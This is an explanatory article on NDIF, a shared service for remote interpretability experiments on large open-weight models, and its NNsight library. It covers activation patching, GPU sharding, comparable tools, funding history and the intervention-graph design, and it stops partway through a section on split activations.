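# The National Deep Inference Fabric: remote experiments on the internals of large open-weight models

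## What the service does and the terms needed to follow it

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a research computing service for studying the internal computations of large language models. It keeps models loaded on shared GPUs, the processors that run them, and researchers remotely send it experiments that read or change the numbers a model computes between input and output. The models are open-weight, which means their developers offer the trained parameters for download, though not always the training data or code. According to NDIF, a team at Northeastern University in Boston develops the service with a grant from the US National Science Foundation, and Delta, a cluster at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, provides the computing capacity.

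A researcher starts an experiment by writing a short Python script on a laptop. The script uses NNsight, a library from the team behind NDIF, and names a model, such as Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta language model with 8 billion parameters. The laptop never needs those parameters. According to *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the library and the service, NNsight first downloads only the model's configuration and uses it to build an empty copy with placeholders for the parameters. The researcher can then refer to any part of the model by name and, inside an indented block of code, specify which internal values to read, overwrite or keep. Adding `remote=True` sends the block to NDIF, which runs it on a copy of the model already loaded in GPU memory. This is called remote execution. Only values marked with `.save()` return to the laptop, and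 they can be very small. In an experiment on a model's knowledge of landmarks, for example, the laptop may receive a single integer that stands for the word "Rome" in the model's vocabulary.

### Layers, activations and interventions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. To compute these scores, the model first turns each token of the text into a list of numbers, then passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new lists from the previous layer's lists, mixing in information from earlier tokens. The parameters are the numbers, learned in training, that determine what each layer computes, and they stay the same for every input. The activations are the numbers that the layers produce for a particular input. A forward pass is one run of an input through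 all the layers.

Even a small model produces many activations. In an example from the documentation for NDIF's *nnsight* library, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, processes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". This text is ten tokens long, and one layer outputs 768 numbers for each token, or 7,680 activations in total.

An intervention is a change to the activations during a forward pass. Later layers then compute on the altered values as if the model had produced them itself. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give an example using Llama 3.1 8B and the words "The truth is the". Their code sets only three numbers inside layer 16, at the last token, to 10. This reverses the meaning of the model's continuation, for instance from "truth" to "lie".

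Many experiments also need gradients. A gradient measures how strongly a number at the end of the computation, such as the score of the token "Paris", responds to a tiny change in an earlier number. If the gradient for an activation is 2, raising that activation by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.02. The software obtains gradients from a backward pass, which starts at the output and works back through the layers. One backward pass gives the gradient for every activation, which helps when the researcher does not yet know which activations to study.

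### Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching is the standard way of finding where a model carries a piece of information. The researcher copies an activation from one input's computation into another's and watches what happens to the output. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues demonstrate it with two sentences, "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and "The Louvre is located in the city of". Left alone, Llama 3.1 8B continues the second with "Paris". Their listing runs the model locally; in the library's newer syntax, and with the remote flag added, its core comes to this:

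```python
prompts = ["The Colosseum is located in the city of",
           "The Louvre is located in the city of"]

with model.trace(prompts, remote=True):
    layer = model.model.layers[5]
    layer.output[1, 6] = layer.output[0, 5]
    answer = model.output.logits[1, -1].argmax().save()
```

Both sentences go through the model in one forward pass, the Colosseum sentence as row 0 and the Louvre sentence as row 1. At layer 5 (the sixth layer, since Python counts from zero), the middle line of the block copies the activations at the last token of "Colosseum", a list of 4,096 numbers, over the activations at the last token of "Louvre". The remaining layers then run as usual. The final line saves the highest-scoring next token for the Louvre sentence, which is now "Rome" even though the sentence's text is unchanged.

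The last token of the name is used because it is the first place where the whole name is available. At each position, a model of this kind can use only that token and the ones before it. Experiments also support this choice. Northeastern University's *Week 5*, a page from a course on interpretability (the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs), summarises work by Meng and colleagues from 2022 on the sentence "The Space Needle is located in the city of". They added noise to the input until the model lost the answer "Seattle", then restored the original activations one place at a time. Restoring those in the middle layers at the last token of "Space Needle" did the most to recover the answer.

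The course page also advises changing only one thing between the two sentences and keeping their structure identical. Here only the landmark differs, so any effect of the copied numbers must be related to the landmark.

Patching an activation from one meaningful sentence into another tests whether it is sufficient to change the output. The usual test of whether it is necessary is to replace it with noise or zeros and see whether the behaviour breaks down. The copied numbers carry the combined work of all the layers up to layer 5, so the switch to "Rome" does not show that the model stores the location of the Colosseum in that layer. They may hold little more than the identity of the building, from which later layers work out the city. Telling these possibilities apart requires repeating the patch at many depths.

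It also takes more than one pair of sentences. The course page defines a measure for this, the average indirect effect. For each patch, the researcher computes

effect = P(answer with the patch) − P(answer without it)

where the answer is the one that belongs to the source of the copied activation, and then averages over many examples. If the probability of "Rome" rose from 0.01 to 0.81, the effect for that pair would be 0.80.

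Such a search gets expensive quickly. A model with 100 layers and a sentence of ten tokens offers 1,000 places to patch, hence 1,000 patched runs for every pair of sentences. Gradients provide a shortcut, known as attribution patching:

estimated effect ≈ gradient × (source activation − original activation)

A few passes through the model now cover every place at once. The results are less accurate, because the formula assumes the model's response is linear, and the difference between two landmarks may be too large for that assumption to hold. The workflow on the course page therefore uses gradients to find the best candidates and real patches to check them. Researchers who want to work this way need to read activations, overwrite them and obtain gradients, all on the same model.

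### What a commercial interface leaves out

An ordinary commercial interface offers none of these. *The Fabric*, NDIF's description of its service, contrasts NDIF with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whose users send inputs and receive outputs but cannot observe or alter the computation in between. A researcher using such an interface could not fetch the values at layer 5 for one landmark sentence or insert them into the other. The researcher could send both sentences and get back "Rome" and "Paris". If the interface also returned token probabilities, it would support the last step of the experiment, measuring the effect.

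Prompting does not remove this limitation. Telling the model that the Louvre has moved to Rome would probably change its answer. But the new input would also change the activations in every layer, so a researcher could not tell which of them carry the location.

The obstacle is partly policy. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that a company could technically support such experiments while keeping its parameters secret, and they encourage commercial providers to do so. They also acknowledge a key limitation of their own system, which gives no access to closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude.

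### Memory and shards

With an open-weight model the researcher can, in principle, download the parameters and do everything described so far without any service. For the largest models the difficulty is then memory. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, the service's home page, lists Llama 3.1 405B among the models available remotely. It has 405 billion parameters, and in the usual 16-bit format each takes 2 bytes:

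405 billion × 2 bytes = 810 billion bytes = 810 GB

A high-end research GPU such as Nvidia's A100 or H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the 810 GB of weights alone need at least eleven of them. The weights of Llama 3.1 8B take 16 GB and fit on one, while those of a model with 70 billion parameters take 140 GB and need two. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues likewise judge that laboratories with such GPUs can manage models of up to 70 billion parameters, and that larger models are much more expensive and technically complex to run.

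Eleven GPUs is a minimum, since the activations also need memory. A backward pass needs much more, because the software must keep values from the forward pass. A typical server has eight GPUs, with 640 GB in total, so the model does not fit on one server. Delta includes newer H200 GPUs, which hold 141 GB each, and six of those would be enough for the weights.

A model too large for one GPU has to be split across several. Each GPU holds part of the parameters, called a shard, and the GPUs exchange partial results as they compute. For its largest models, NDIF's first version split every layer across all the GPUs, which makes experiments harder to run.

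The "truth" and "lie" experiment shows how. It sets three of the 14,336 numbers in an inner step of layer 16, at positions 394, 5,490 and 8,929. On a single GPU, this takes one line of code. If four GPUs share the layer, each holds 3,584 of the numbers. Position 394 is still position 394 on the first GPU, but position 5,490 becomes position 1,906 on the second, and position 8,929 becomes position 1,761 on the third. The fourth GPU has nothing to change. Code that ignores the split will fail or, worse, change the wrong numbers without raising an error. Even if the code handles this split, it won't work for any other, so a colleague with a different set of machines has to rewrite it for reasons unrelated to the scientific question.

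In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, NDIF's server gathers the pieces of an activation into a whole before the experiment uses it and divides the result up again afterwards, so the researcher writes the same code as for a single GPU.

### The library, the service and the models

NDIF's *Get Started* page describes NNsight as a Python package for interpreting and manipulating the internals of deep learning models, and NDIF as a free inference service that hosts large open-weight models for researchers. Anyone can install NNsight and run it on their own hardware without an account. It works with any model written in PyTorch, the most common framework for neural networks in research. NDIF consists of shared servers and the software that runs experiments on the models loaded there, and using it requires a key. The team recommends developing a method on a small model locally,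 then running the same code on a large one through NDIF.

The models come from other organisations. Meta trained the Llama models, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the DeepSeek-R1 models that the same page mentions. NDIF can therefore offer only models that their developers choose to release, so how close its users can get to the most capable systems depends partly on those developers.

The distinction also affects what counts as an achievement of the service. A paper that used NNsight to study GPT-2 on a laptop is evidence that the library is useful, but not that the shared servers are. Even a study that ran on NDIF may have used a model small enough for the researchers' own GPU, in which case the service saved them some trouble but they could have done the study without it.

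Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues use the word "democratizing" in their paper's title and write that their tools let researchers explore neural networks at a scale that computing, engineering and financial constraints had previously prevented. Accepting that claim requires answers to three questions. Does the service give correct results on very large models, at a tolerable speed, while many people share the same hardware safely? Who has used it, and for what research? Has it brought academics any closer to the industry laboratories, whose researchers can study the internals of the closed models that NDIF cannot host?

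## 2021 to 2024: why a shared service was proposed and how it was funded

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue for a shared service using a survey of the models that interpretability researchers had studied. They began with the 411 works cited in a 2024 review of the field by Ferrando and colleagues. They excluded papers from before 2019 and anything without experiments on a model, such as surveys, tutorials and software descriptions. They also excluded papers that used only closed models, custom-built models or architectures other than the transformer. For each of the remaining 184 papers, they noted the largest open-weight model it used and looked up that model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

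Of the papers published since February 2023, when Meta released its first Llama models, 60.6% studied no model that scored 40% or more. Only a few studied models that scored 70% or more. The survey also found that the median open model released in 2019 and 2020 had 2.7 times as many parameters as the median model researchers studied. In 2024, the ratio was 10.3.

### Problems with the survey

All 184 papers come from one review, a primer by Ferrando and colleagues on the internal workings of transformer language models. A primer favours studies that explain a mechanism in detail, and those are easiest to do on small models, so a broader sample of papers from the same years might show a smaller gap. However, counting only the largest model in each paper makes the gap look smaller than it is, because a team that spends a year on GPT-2 and then repeats one test on a model with 70 billion parameters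 counts as having studied the large one.

MMLU is also a rough guide. It measures exam knowledge, while an interpretability researcher may want to know how a model copies a name from earlier in a sentence, which GPT-2 does well enough to study. The 40% threshold also groups very different models together. Meta reported about 35% for the smallest of the first Llama models, so a paper on that model falls into the same group as a paper on GPT-2, which is four years older. A few models had no score, mostly relatives of BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues estimated their scores from models of similar size. Estimating them probably has little effect on the 60.6%, since models this small would fall below 40% on any reasonable estimate.

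The dates are a bigger problem for the ratio of 10.3. The review by Ferrando and colleagues first appeared around the start of May 2024, but Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues took the sizes of released models from Epoch AI's database, which they last accessed on 30 September. Unless later revisions of the review added many papers, the studied models for 2024 stop in the spring while the released models run into the autumn. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, came out in July, too late for the review's first version to include any research on it. The database also covers notable models, which presumably leaves out many small releases. Still, even if the true ratio for 2024 was half of 10.3, it would be nearly double the earlier figure.

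The survey recorded which models researchers used but not their reasons. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write only that engineering and infrastructure may explain part of the gap. There are other reasons to pick a small model. Tracing a mechanism can take thousands of patched runs, which take little compute on GPT-2. Researchers can also check a new method against earlier results on the same model. And some questions need more than a model's final parameters. The Pythia models, which the non-profit group EleutherAI released in 2023, come with their training data and with copies saved at many points during training, so a researcher can see when a mechanism forms. The largest has 12 billion parameters. In 2024, no open model near the size of Llama 3.1 405B came with the same materials.

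Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, already had the means to study large models. In December 2021 the company published a description of its internal tool for experiments on the largest models it trained. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which the company published alongside it, analysed models with at most two layers. So people who could have worked on very large models still had good reasons to begin with tiny ones, and some of the gap in the survey would probably remain even if access were free. But unlike most academics, Anthropic's researchers could move on to larger models when their research required it.

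### Supercomputers and offloading

An academic who wanted to study a large model normally applied for time on a supercomputer. The computing centre assigned them whole machines for the length of a job. The researcher then had to load the model, split it across the GPUs, and adapt the experiment's code to the split.

Running a separate copy for each group is wasteful when many groups study the same model. BLOOM, an open model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters, takes 352 GB in the usual 16-bit format, so it needs five GPUs with 80 GB each. Ten groups with their own copies need fifty GPUs. Those GPUs may sit idle for long stretches, because an experiment can finish in seconds and produce results that take the researcher an hour to read. NDIF likewise contrasts supercomputers, which handle large, coarse jobs, with the shared service, where a task may last a fraction of a second.

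A cheaper option is offloading, which needs only one GPU. The parameters stay in the computer's ordinary memory or on its disk, and the software moves them onto the GPU one layer at a time. Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues (2022) report in *Petals* that generating each token with BLOOM this way takes at least 5.5 seconds from ordinary memory and 22 seconds from disk. At those speeds, a 100-token reply would take about nine minutes from memory and 37 minutes from disk.

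Offloading can be faster than these figures in interpretability work. Activation patching often needs only the next token, and a researcher can run many sentences through the model together, so each layer moves onto the GPU only once per batch. Borzunov and colleagues measured about 170 tokens per second for offloading on a single A100 with 64 sequences at a time, close to the 179 they measured for their own system. But the computer needs hundreds of gigabytes of memory, and the researcher still does all the engineering alone.

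### Garçon: a shared tool inside one company

*Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool at Anthropic that comes closer to NDIF than any of this. A researcher at the company starts a server by giving it a name and the location of a model, and the software works out how many GPUs it needs. From a notebook, the researcher attaches small Python functions to named points in the model. When a forward pass reaches one of these points, the server runs the function on the activations there. The function can record the activations or return altered ones for the later layers to use. If the model occupies several machines, the software gathers the results from all of them.

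Running the function next to the model greatly reduces how much data has to be sent to the researcher. Elhage and colleagues give the example of finding the tokens that most strongly activate each neuron (a single number in a layer's inner step) across up to millions of texts. The function keeps a running list of the top ten for each neuron and discards everything else. They estimate that sending all the activations to the researcher instead would make the job orders of magnitude slower.

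Their team came to use Garçon for nearly all its interpretability work, including on models small enough to run in a notebook. Loading even a medium-sized model takes time, so the team kept servers running for the common ones, and a researcher with a new idea could see a first result much sooner. Shared, preloaded models therefore help with small models too, an advantage unrelated to the survey's gap.

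Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that Garçon could not be shared in the way NDIF is. Garçon runs whatever code a user sends, so they consider it unsafe to put several users on one copy of a model and say each user must start a separate copy. They are right about the risk but overstate the need for separate copies, since Elhage and colleagues write that Garçon's server keeps each connection's recordings apart so that several users can share it.

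The arrangement requires trust, because a function that can do anything on the server could, by accident or on purpose, change the model's parameters or interfere with someone else's experiment. That risk is acceptable among colleagues in one company, but not in a public service shared by thousands of strangers. Outsiders could not use Garçon anyway. It is only about 1,000 lines of code, but the code depends heavily on Anthropic's infrastructure, and the models behind it are closed.

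### Petals: a model spread over volunteers' machines

Petals takes the opposite approach to trust and runs the model on volunteers' GPUs, each of which holds a few consecutive layers. The user's computer turns the text into lists of numbers and sends them to the machine with the first layers. Each machine runs its layers and sends the results to the next, and the user's computer works out the next token from the final results. BLOOM would need 44 machines with 8 GB GPUs. Borzunov and colleagues halve this to 22 by storing the parameters in 8 bits instead of 16, with little effect on benchmark scores.

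In a test with 14 servers across Europe and North America, the system generated 0.83 tokens per second, compared with 0.18 for the fastest offloading. If a volunteer's machine drops out, the user's software finds a replacement and resends the earlier inputs. The user's computer does not need a GPU, but it needs at least 12 GB of memory for BLOOM.

Petals also lets researchers see and change activations between layers. Their custom code stays on their own computers, so volunteers don't have to run a stranger's program. Users can also train small additions to the model, which they store on their own computers. The volunteers' machines return gradients but leave their own parameters unchanged, so several people can train different additions on the same machines at once.

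The price is that the activations have to travel to the code. BLOOM produces 14,336 numbers per token at each layer. For a text of 1,000 tokens, that comes to

14,336 × 1,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 28.7 MB

One transfer takes about 9 seconds at 25 megabits per second, the connection speed Borzunov and colleagues recommend for users, or half that with the compression Petals uses between machines. An intervention needs a transfer in each direction, so changing 20 layers in turn would take about three minutes for the transfers alone, even with compression. NDIF's team later measured this delay in a direct comparison.

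The experiment that turns "truth" into "lie" sets three numbers partway through a layer, but a volunteer's machine in Petals normally runs the layer from start to finish without sending those numbers out. A researcher could host that layer on a machine with custom code, but would then have to do some of the engineering that Petals was meant to spare people. NDIF's designers wanted strangers to share one copy of the model, as in Petals, and wanted each experiment to run beside the model, as in Garçon, so they had to find a way to run strangers' experiments safely.

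### The policy argument for structured access

These tools address the cost of running large models, while a parallel debate in AI policy concerned secrecy. A company may keep a model's parameters private because it fears misuse or wants to protect its business, but this also shuts out researchers who would study the model's safety. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) proposes a compromise in which the developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets outsiders use it under two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or copying the model to get around the use controls. An early example is OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users could access over the internet but not download.

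Shevlane thought that interpretability research could fit into this scheme. An outside researcher would upload an analysis tool, and the developer would run it on the private model and send back the results. NDIF works in nearly the same way. Shevlane left open how deep the analysis could go before the results helped someone recreate the model. Perhaps a developer could let researchers examine whole layers but not individual neurons. The chapter also proposes a central organisation to host models for developers who cannot afford such a system themselves, with expert staff to decide who gets access to what.

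Bucknall and Trager (2023) took up the idea in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, which considers the least access that would let outside researchers do useful work. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) recommends common rules for giving academics access to industry's models. It suggests that the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US programme to provide researchers with computing power and data, could set these rules. It also warns that such schemes might favour well-connected institutions.

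Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues cite work by Shevlane and by Bucknall and Trager as evidence of a need that their system meets. This is only partly convincing, because structured access lets people study a model without giving it to them, whereas anyone may download an open-weight model and most academics lack only the hardware to run it. NDIF can show that an outside researcher's experiment runs well on a host's machines, but not that a company would accept the same arrangement for a closed model. Llama's parameters can already be downloaded, so a leak would do no harm, and hosting them doesn't address companies' worries about theft, misuse and competition.

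Shevlane also distinguishes two senses of "democratizing" a technology. The first is letting more people use it. The second, which Shevlane considers closer to the political meaning of the word, is giving people a collective say in how developers design and deploy it. This distinction helps answer the objection that structured access gives developers too much power, because handing out the technology would not by itself give anyone a say over it, while governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access. NDIF's claim concerns only the first sense. Its users can examine a Llama model in detail, but they have no more influence than before over what Meta trains next.

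### The award from the National Science Foundation

In spring 2024, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern University for the National Deep Inference Fabric. NSF said that large models often had more than 100 billion parameters, and that researchers without adequate computing resources could not investigate how they worked. The project would give US researchers a platform that reveals a model's internal computations, which NSF described as "a capability currently unavailable in academia".

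Northeastern University's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence* (2 May 2024) goes further than NSF and states that no infrastructure with this capability existed. NSF's wording is more accurate, since Anthropic had been using Garçon for more than two years. The university acknowledged that the closed models behind ChatGPT and Gemini would remain inaccessible.

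The award, number 2408455, is a cooperative agreement, a type of federal funding in which the agency expects to take an active part in the project. It runs from 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028, according to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, a commercial site's copy of the federal record. NSF first obligated (legally committed) $1,609,400 and had raised this to $6,191,643 by August 2025, about a third of the way through the award period. That was about 69% of the announced $9 million, and the other $2.8 million was planned but not yet obligated.

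NSF's award abstract lists three things to build. Two became NDIF's shared servers and the NNsight library. The third is a national training programme with online modules, course materials and in-person workshops, meant to produce experts who would help others at their own institutions.

Eleni Miltsakaki, NSF's programme director for the project, also linked it to the White House executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but in August HigherGov still listed the award as ongoing.

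David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern, leads the project. His co-investigators, also at Northeastern, are Jonathan Bell, Carla Brodley, Arjun Guha and Byron Wallace. Bau and Meng were among the researchers who ran the Space Needle experiments on where a model recalls facts. They worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and is one of the small models in the survey. The study is one of the best known in the field, and it shows how much researchers can learn from a small model. A service like NDIF lets people test whether the same mechanism operates in a model hundreds of times larger.

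Besides NSF, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much research on AI safety, for supporting Bau and five co-authors. Two others had separate grants or fellowships. The $9 million therefore understates the cost of developing the software.

### What the partners promised and supplied

Northeastern took on the software and delivered both the library and a working service. According to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*, the GPUs were to come from DeltaAI, a new cluster at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois. DeltaAI had not yet launched, and NCSA expected it to triple the centre's computing capacity for AI. The cluster is part of NSF's wider portfolio of computing facilities, and HigherGov notes that the Northeastern award includes no planned subawards, which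 are grants passed on to partner institutions. NSF is therefore supporting NDIF through both the grant and the computers, and anyone comparing the service's cost with that of buying GPUs would have to count both.

NCSA provided the computing it had promised, though the machine has since changed. In their acknowledgements, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues credit DeltaAI with providing the primary computing infrastructure, thank several NCSA staff for their help with it, and mention early testers of a pilot with Llama 3.1 405B. By 2026, NDIF named Delta, the centre's older cluster, as its source of computing power. Delta has large H200 GPUs, but it also supplies A40s with only 48 GB each, so even a 70-billion-parameter model in 16 bits needs several of them. The current machine is therefore a better guide to what the service can hold than the announcements of 2024.

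The New England Research Cloud, a shared computing service for universities, had a smaller role that the announcements do not mention. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues thank it for hosting the web front end, which needs little computing power but receives every request from researchers and passes it to the GPUs.

Training is harder to assess. Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI* promises workshops for students and researchers from around the country, drawing on the university's eight US campuses. NDIF's partner for this work is the Public Interest Technology University Network, a consortium of 63 universities and colleges under the think tank New America. NDIF describes the network as helping to develop and support its community of users, but does not specify how many people the network has taught or brought to the service. Membership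 does not mean that anyone at an institution has used NDIF, so the 63 institutions are best read as the network's potential reach. The one tutorial that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues single out for thanks was written by Callum McDougall for ARENA, an AI safety training programme outside the partnership.

The connection with NAIRR is weaker still. Since January 2024, NSF has led a pilot of the programme, in which government agencies and companies contribute computing time, data and software for researchers. NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* lists NAIRR as a supporter of the project, along with NSF, Northeastern, NCSA and the university network, but neither NSF's announcement nor the award abstract mentions NAIRR. This support could mean money, computing time or just an endorsement, so the listing is not enough reason to treat NDIF as the national access standard described in *The Compute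 Divide in Machine Learning*.

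## 2024 to early 2025: the first design, which sends an experiment as a graph

NDIF's first design avoids running strangers' programs by turning each experiment into an intervention graph, a stored list of operations and the points where they attach to the model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues presented this design in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They wanted to separate the researcher's code from the code that runs the model, while still letting researchers express any experiment they could write in ordinary PyTorch.

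### The model as a graph

The design borrows its description of a model from Theano, an early deep learning library. A computation graph is

C = (V, A, E)

V is a set of variable nodes, which stand for values, such as the activations that leave a layer. A is a set of apply nodes, which stand for operations on those values. In NNsight, the apply nodes are PyTorch modules, the named parts that make up a model's code. E is the set of arrows between nodes, and every arrow joins a value to an operation or an operation to a value:

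E ⊆ (V × A) ∪ (A × V)

Each operation can take in several values but produces exactly one. No other operation produces that value, though any number can use it. Theano allows an operation to produce several values, but Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues show that this makes no difference, because an operation can bundle its results into one value. Much NNsight code from this period contains `.output[0]` because of such bundles. NDIF explained in its 2024 introduction to the library that a GPT-2 layer returned a bundle whose first item was the activations.

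The graph must also be acyclic, which means following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. A forward pass meets this condition because each layer depends only on earlier ones.

### Getters, setters and the rule against cycles

An intervention adds a second, smaller graph, C' = (V', A', E'), which holds the researcher's own operations. The full definition is

I = {C', G, S}

where G and S are the two kinds of connection between the researcher's graph and the model. Getters carry values out of the model into the researcher's operations, so G ⊆ V × A'. Setters carry the researcher's values back into the model's operations, so S ⊆ V' × A. An experiment that only records activations has getters and no setters, while activation patching needs both.

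The connections must not form a cycle. Suppose a researcher wants to copy the activations at layer 20 into layer 5 during the same forward pass. Layer 20 cannot run until layer 5 has finished, but layer 5 would have to wait for layer 20. The researcher instead needs two passes, one to obtain the activations and another to insert them.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues state the rule for any getter from a model value v to a researcher's operation a' and any setter from a researcher's value v' to a model operation a. There must be no path from a to v, and none from v' to a'.

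The paper's stated purpose for the rule is to keep the model's graph free of cycles once all the edits are in place, and this is the condition that matters. Applying the rule to a whole experiment would be too strict. It would forbid changing layer 16 and then reading the model's answer, since layer 16 leads to the answer, and almost every intervention study does this. The paper defines C' as a single edit, so the rule presumably applies to one edit at a time. But then it is too weak, because two edits can each pass the test and still depend on each other's results. For example, a layer's attention step computes two sets of numbers side by side, the queries and the keys. One edit could feed the queries into the module that computes the keys, while another feeds the keys into the module that computes the queries. Together the two edits create a cycle, although neither does alone.

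### The "truth" and "lie" example

The experiment that turns "truth" into "lie" is small enough to follow from the code to the graph. In NNsight it looks like this:

```python
from nnsight import LanguageModel

llama = LanguageModel("meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3.1-8B")
positions = [394, 5490, 8929]
down = llama.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj

with llama.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
    down.input[:, -1, positions] = 10
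    out = llama.output.save()

scores = out["logits"][0, -1]
print(llama.tokenizer.decode(scores.argmax()))
```

Inside each layer, the model expands a token's 4,096 numbers to 14,336, and the module `down_proj` then reduces them to 4,096 again. The first line of the indented block changes the three numbers just before they enter `down_proj`, and the index -1 selects the last token.

In the definition's terms, v is the list of numbers on its way into `down_proj`, and a is `down_proj` itself. The researcher's graph contains one operation, a', which sets the three numbers, and one result, v', the altered list. The getter is (v, a') and the setter is (v', a). No path leads from `down_proj` back to its own input, so the edit is valid. The definition never removes arrows, so it doesn't specify that v' replaces v, but the code does replace it, by overwriting the numbers.

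In simplified form, the graph for the whole block has four entries:

```text
1  get    input of layers.16.mlp.down_proj
2  set    node 1, last token, positions 394, 5490, 8929, to 10
3  get    output of the model
4  save   node 3
```

The edit takes six lines in plain PyTorch and three in NNsight. In PyTorch, the researcher writes a function that changes the numbers and attaches it to `down_proj` as a hook, which PyTorch calls each time the module runs, then removes the hook after running the model. The saving of three lines is small. The more important difference is that a hook is live Python code that has to run in the same process as the model, while the four entries above are data, so a researcher can store them in a file, keep old versions or send them to another machine.

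The example only demonstrates the software, since a single prompt would be weak evidence that the three neurons reverse the meaning of sentences in general.

### Deferred execution

Python runs the lines inside the block on the researcher's laptop, but the model does not run at that point. `down.input` is therefore a proxy, an object that stands for a value that will exist later. NNsight changes what ordinary Python operations do to proxies. Adding two of them, taking a slice of one or assigning to part of one adds a node to the graph instead of calculating a value. If the operation has a result, it also returns a new proxy for that result.

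The graph is complete at the end of the block, and NNsight either runs it on a local copy of the model or sends it to NDIF. In both cases, the software that runs the model attaches hooks to the modules the researcher used, so the researcher no longer has to write them. When the forward pass reaches one of these modules, its hook carries out the operations that depend on that module and stops at the first one that needs a later module. The software removes the hooks after the pass.

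The software deletes most intermediate values during the run to free memory. Each node keeps a count of the later nodes that still need its value, and the software deletes the value when the count reaches zero. Calling `.save()` adds a node that never releases the value, so the count stays above zero and the value remains in memory until the researcher can collect it.

What the researcher saves determines how much data travels. The listing above saves the model's whole output and picks the highest-scoring token afterwards on the laptop. The prompt is five tokens long, including a marker that the model's tokenizer adds at the start, and Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. At 2 bytes per score, the laptop receives

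5 × 128,256 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.3 MB

Moving the `argmax` step into the block would reduce this to a single integer. The difference matters mainly when an experiment runs thousands of long prompts.

Gradients work the same way. Reading `.grad` on a proxy adds a node that collects the gradient when the backward pass reaches that value. The paper's code for attribution patching reads the gradients several lines before the line that starts the backward pass. This order works because the lines only describe work to do later, whereas in ordinary PyTorch the gradients would not exist yet. A researcher can also change gradients, and another of the paper's listings sets one layer's gradient to zero and doubles another's.

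### A skeleton of the model, and checks without numbers

NNsight can build the graph from the empty copy of the model on the laptop, because this requires only the names and arrangement of the model's modules, not its parameters. For each block of parameters, the copy holds a placeholder that records only the block's shape and number type. NNsight also builds a matching tree of objects, one for each module, which provide the `.input` and `.output` that the researcher uses in code.

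The skeleton also lets researchers catch some mistakes before sending anything. PyTorch can run a model on fake tensors. A tensor is a block of numbers, and a fake one has a shape and a number type but no contents. NNsight can run fake tensors through the skeleton and record the shape of every module's input and output, a step called scanning. It can also try the researcher's operations on the fake tensors, a step called validation. If the researcher multiplies a list of 4,096 numbers by a matrix that expects 8,192, the error appears on the laptop within moments.

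Shapes also help researchers write experiments. To add random noise to a layer's activations, a researcher must create noise of the same shape, and can read that shape from a proxy even though the proxy has no values.

But a shape check can't find a mistake that leaves the shapes intact. If the researcher types 395 instead of 394, the experiment changes the wrong neuron and still passes every check. According to NNsight's *Changelog* (2024), version 0.3, released on 29 August 2024, also turned these checks, called scanning and validation, off by default, so a researcher had to know about them and switch them on.

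### The path of one request

Suppose a researcher runs an experiment on Llama 3.1 405B. The request goes through these steps:

1. When the block ends, NNsight converts the graph to JSON, a common text format for structured data, and sends it to NDIF's web front end.
2. The front end hands the graph to Ray, an open-source system that distributes work across machines. The graph goes into Ray's shared storage and the request joins a queue.
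3. A routing service reads which model the request names and passes it to the GPUs that hold that model.
4. Each GPU's share of the model has its own process. The process for the first share, the head shard, receives the request and forwards it to the others. None of them starts until all have the complete graph.
5. Every shard turns the JSON back into a graph and runs its part of the model, exchanging partial results with the other shards. The researcher's operations run at the points where they attach.
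6. The head shard collects the saved values and places them in a store at the front end.
7. The head shard tells the researcher's computer that the job is finished. It uses a WebSocket, a connection that stays open in both directions.
8. NNsight downloads the results and puts them into the local copy of the graph, so that a variable such as `out` now holds real numbers.

The notice in step 7 is separate from the download in step 8, so the laptop doesn't need to keep checking whether the results are ready. For the researcher, all eight steps happen at the end of the indented block, and the next line of the script runs as if the model had been on the laptop.

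When NDIF first loads a very large model, it also starts with a skeleton and fills it one piece at a time, splitting each piece among the GPUs as it arrives. This limits how much unsplit data has to be in memory at once.

Anyone can install the same server software elsewhere. NDIF's development guide, published with the code, explains how to start the services in Docker containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. A script then sends three NNsight requests to the new server as a test.

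### Gathering a split activation and dividing it again

Every shard works from the same graph, which refers to positions in the complete list of activations. When an activation is split across GPUs, NDIF records which GPU holds which piece, gathers the pieces for the researcher's operations, and then uses the record to split the result again.

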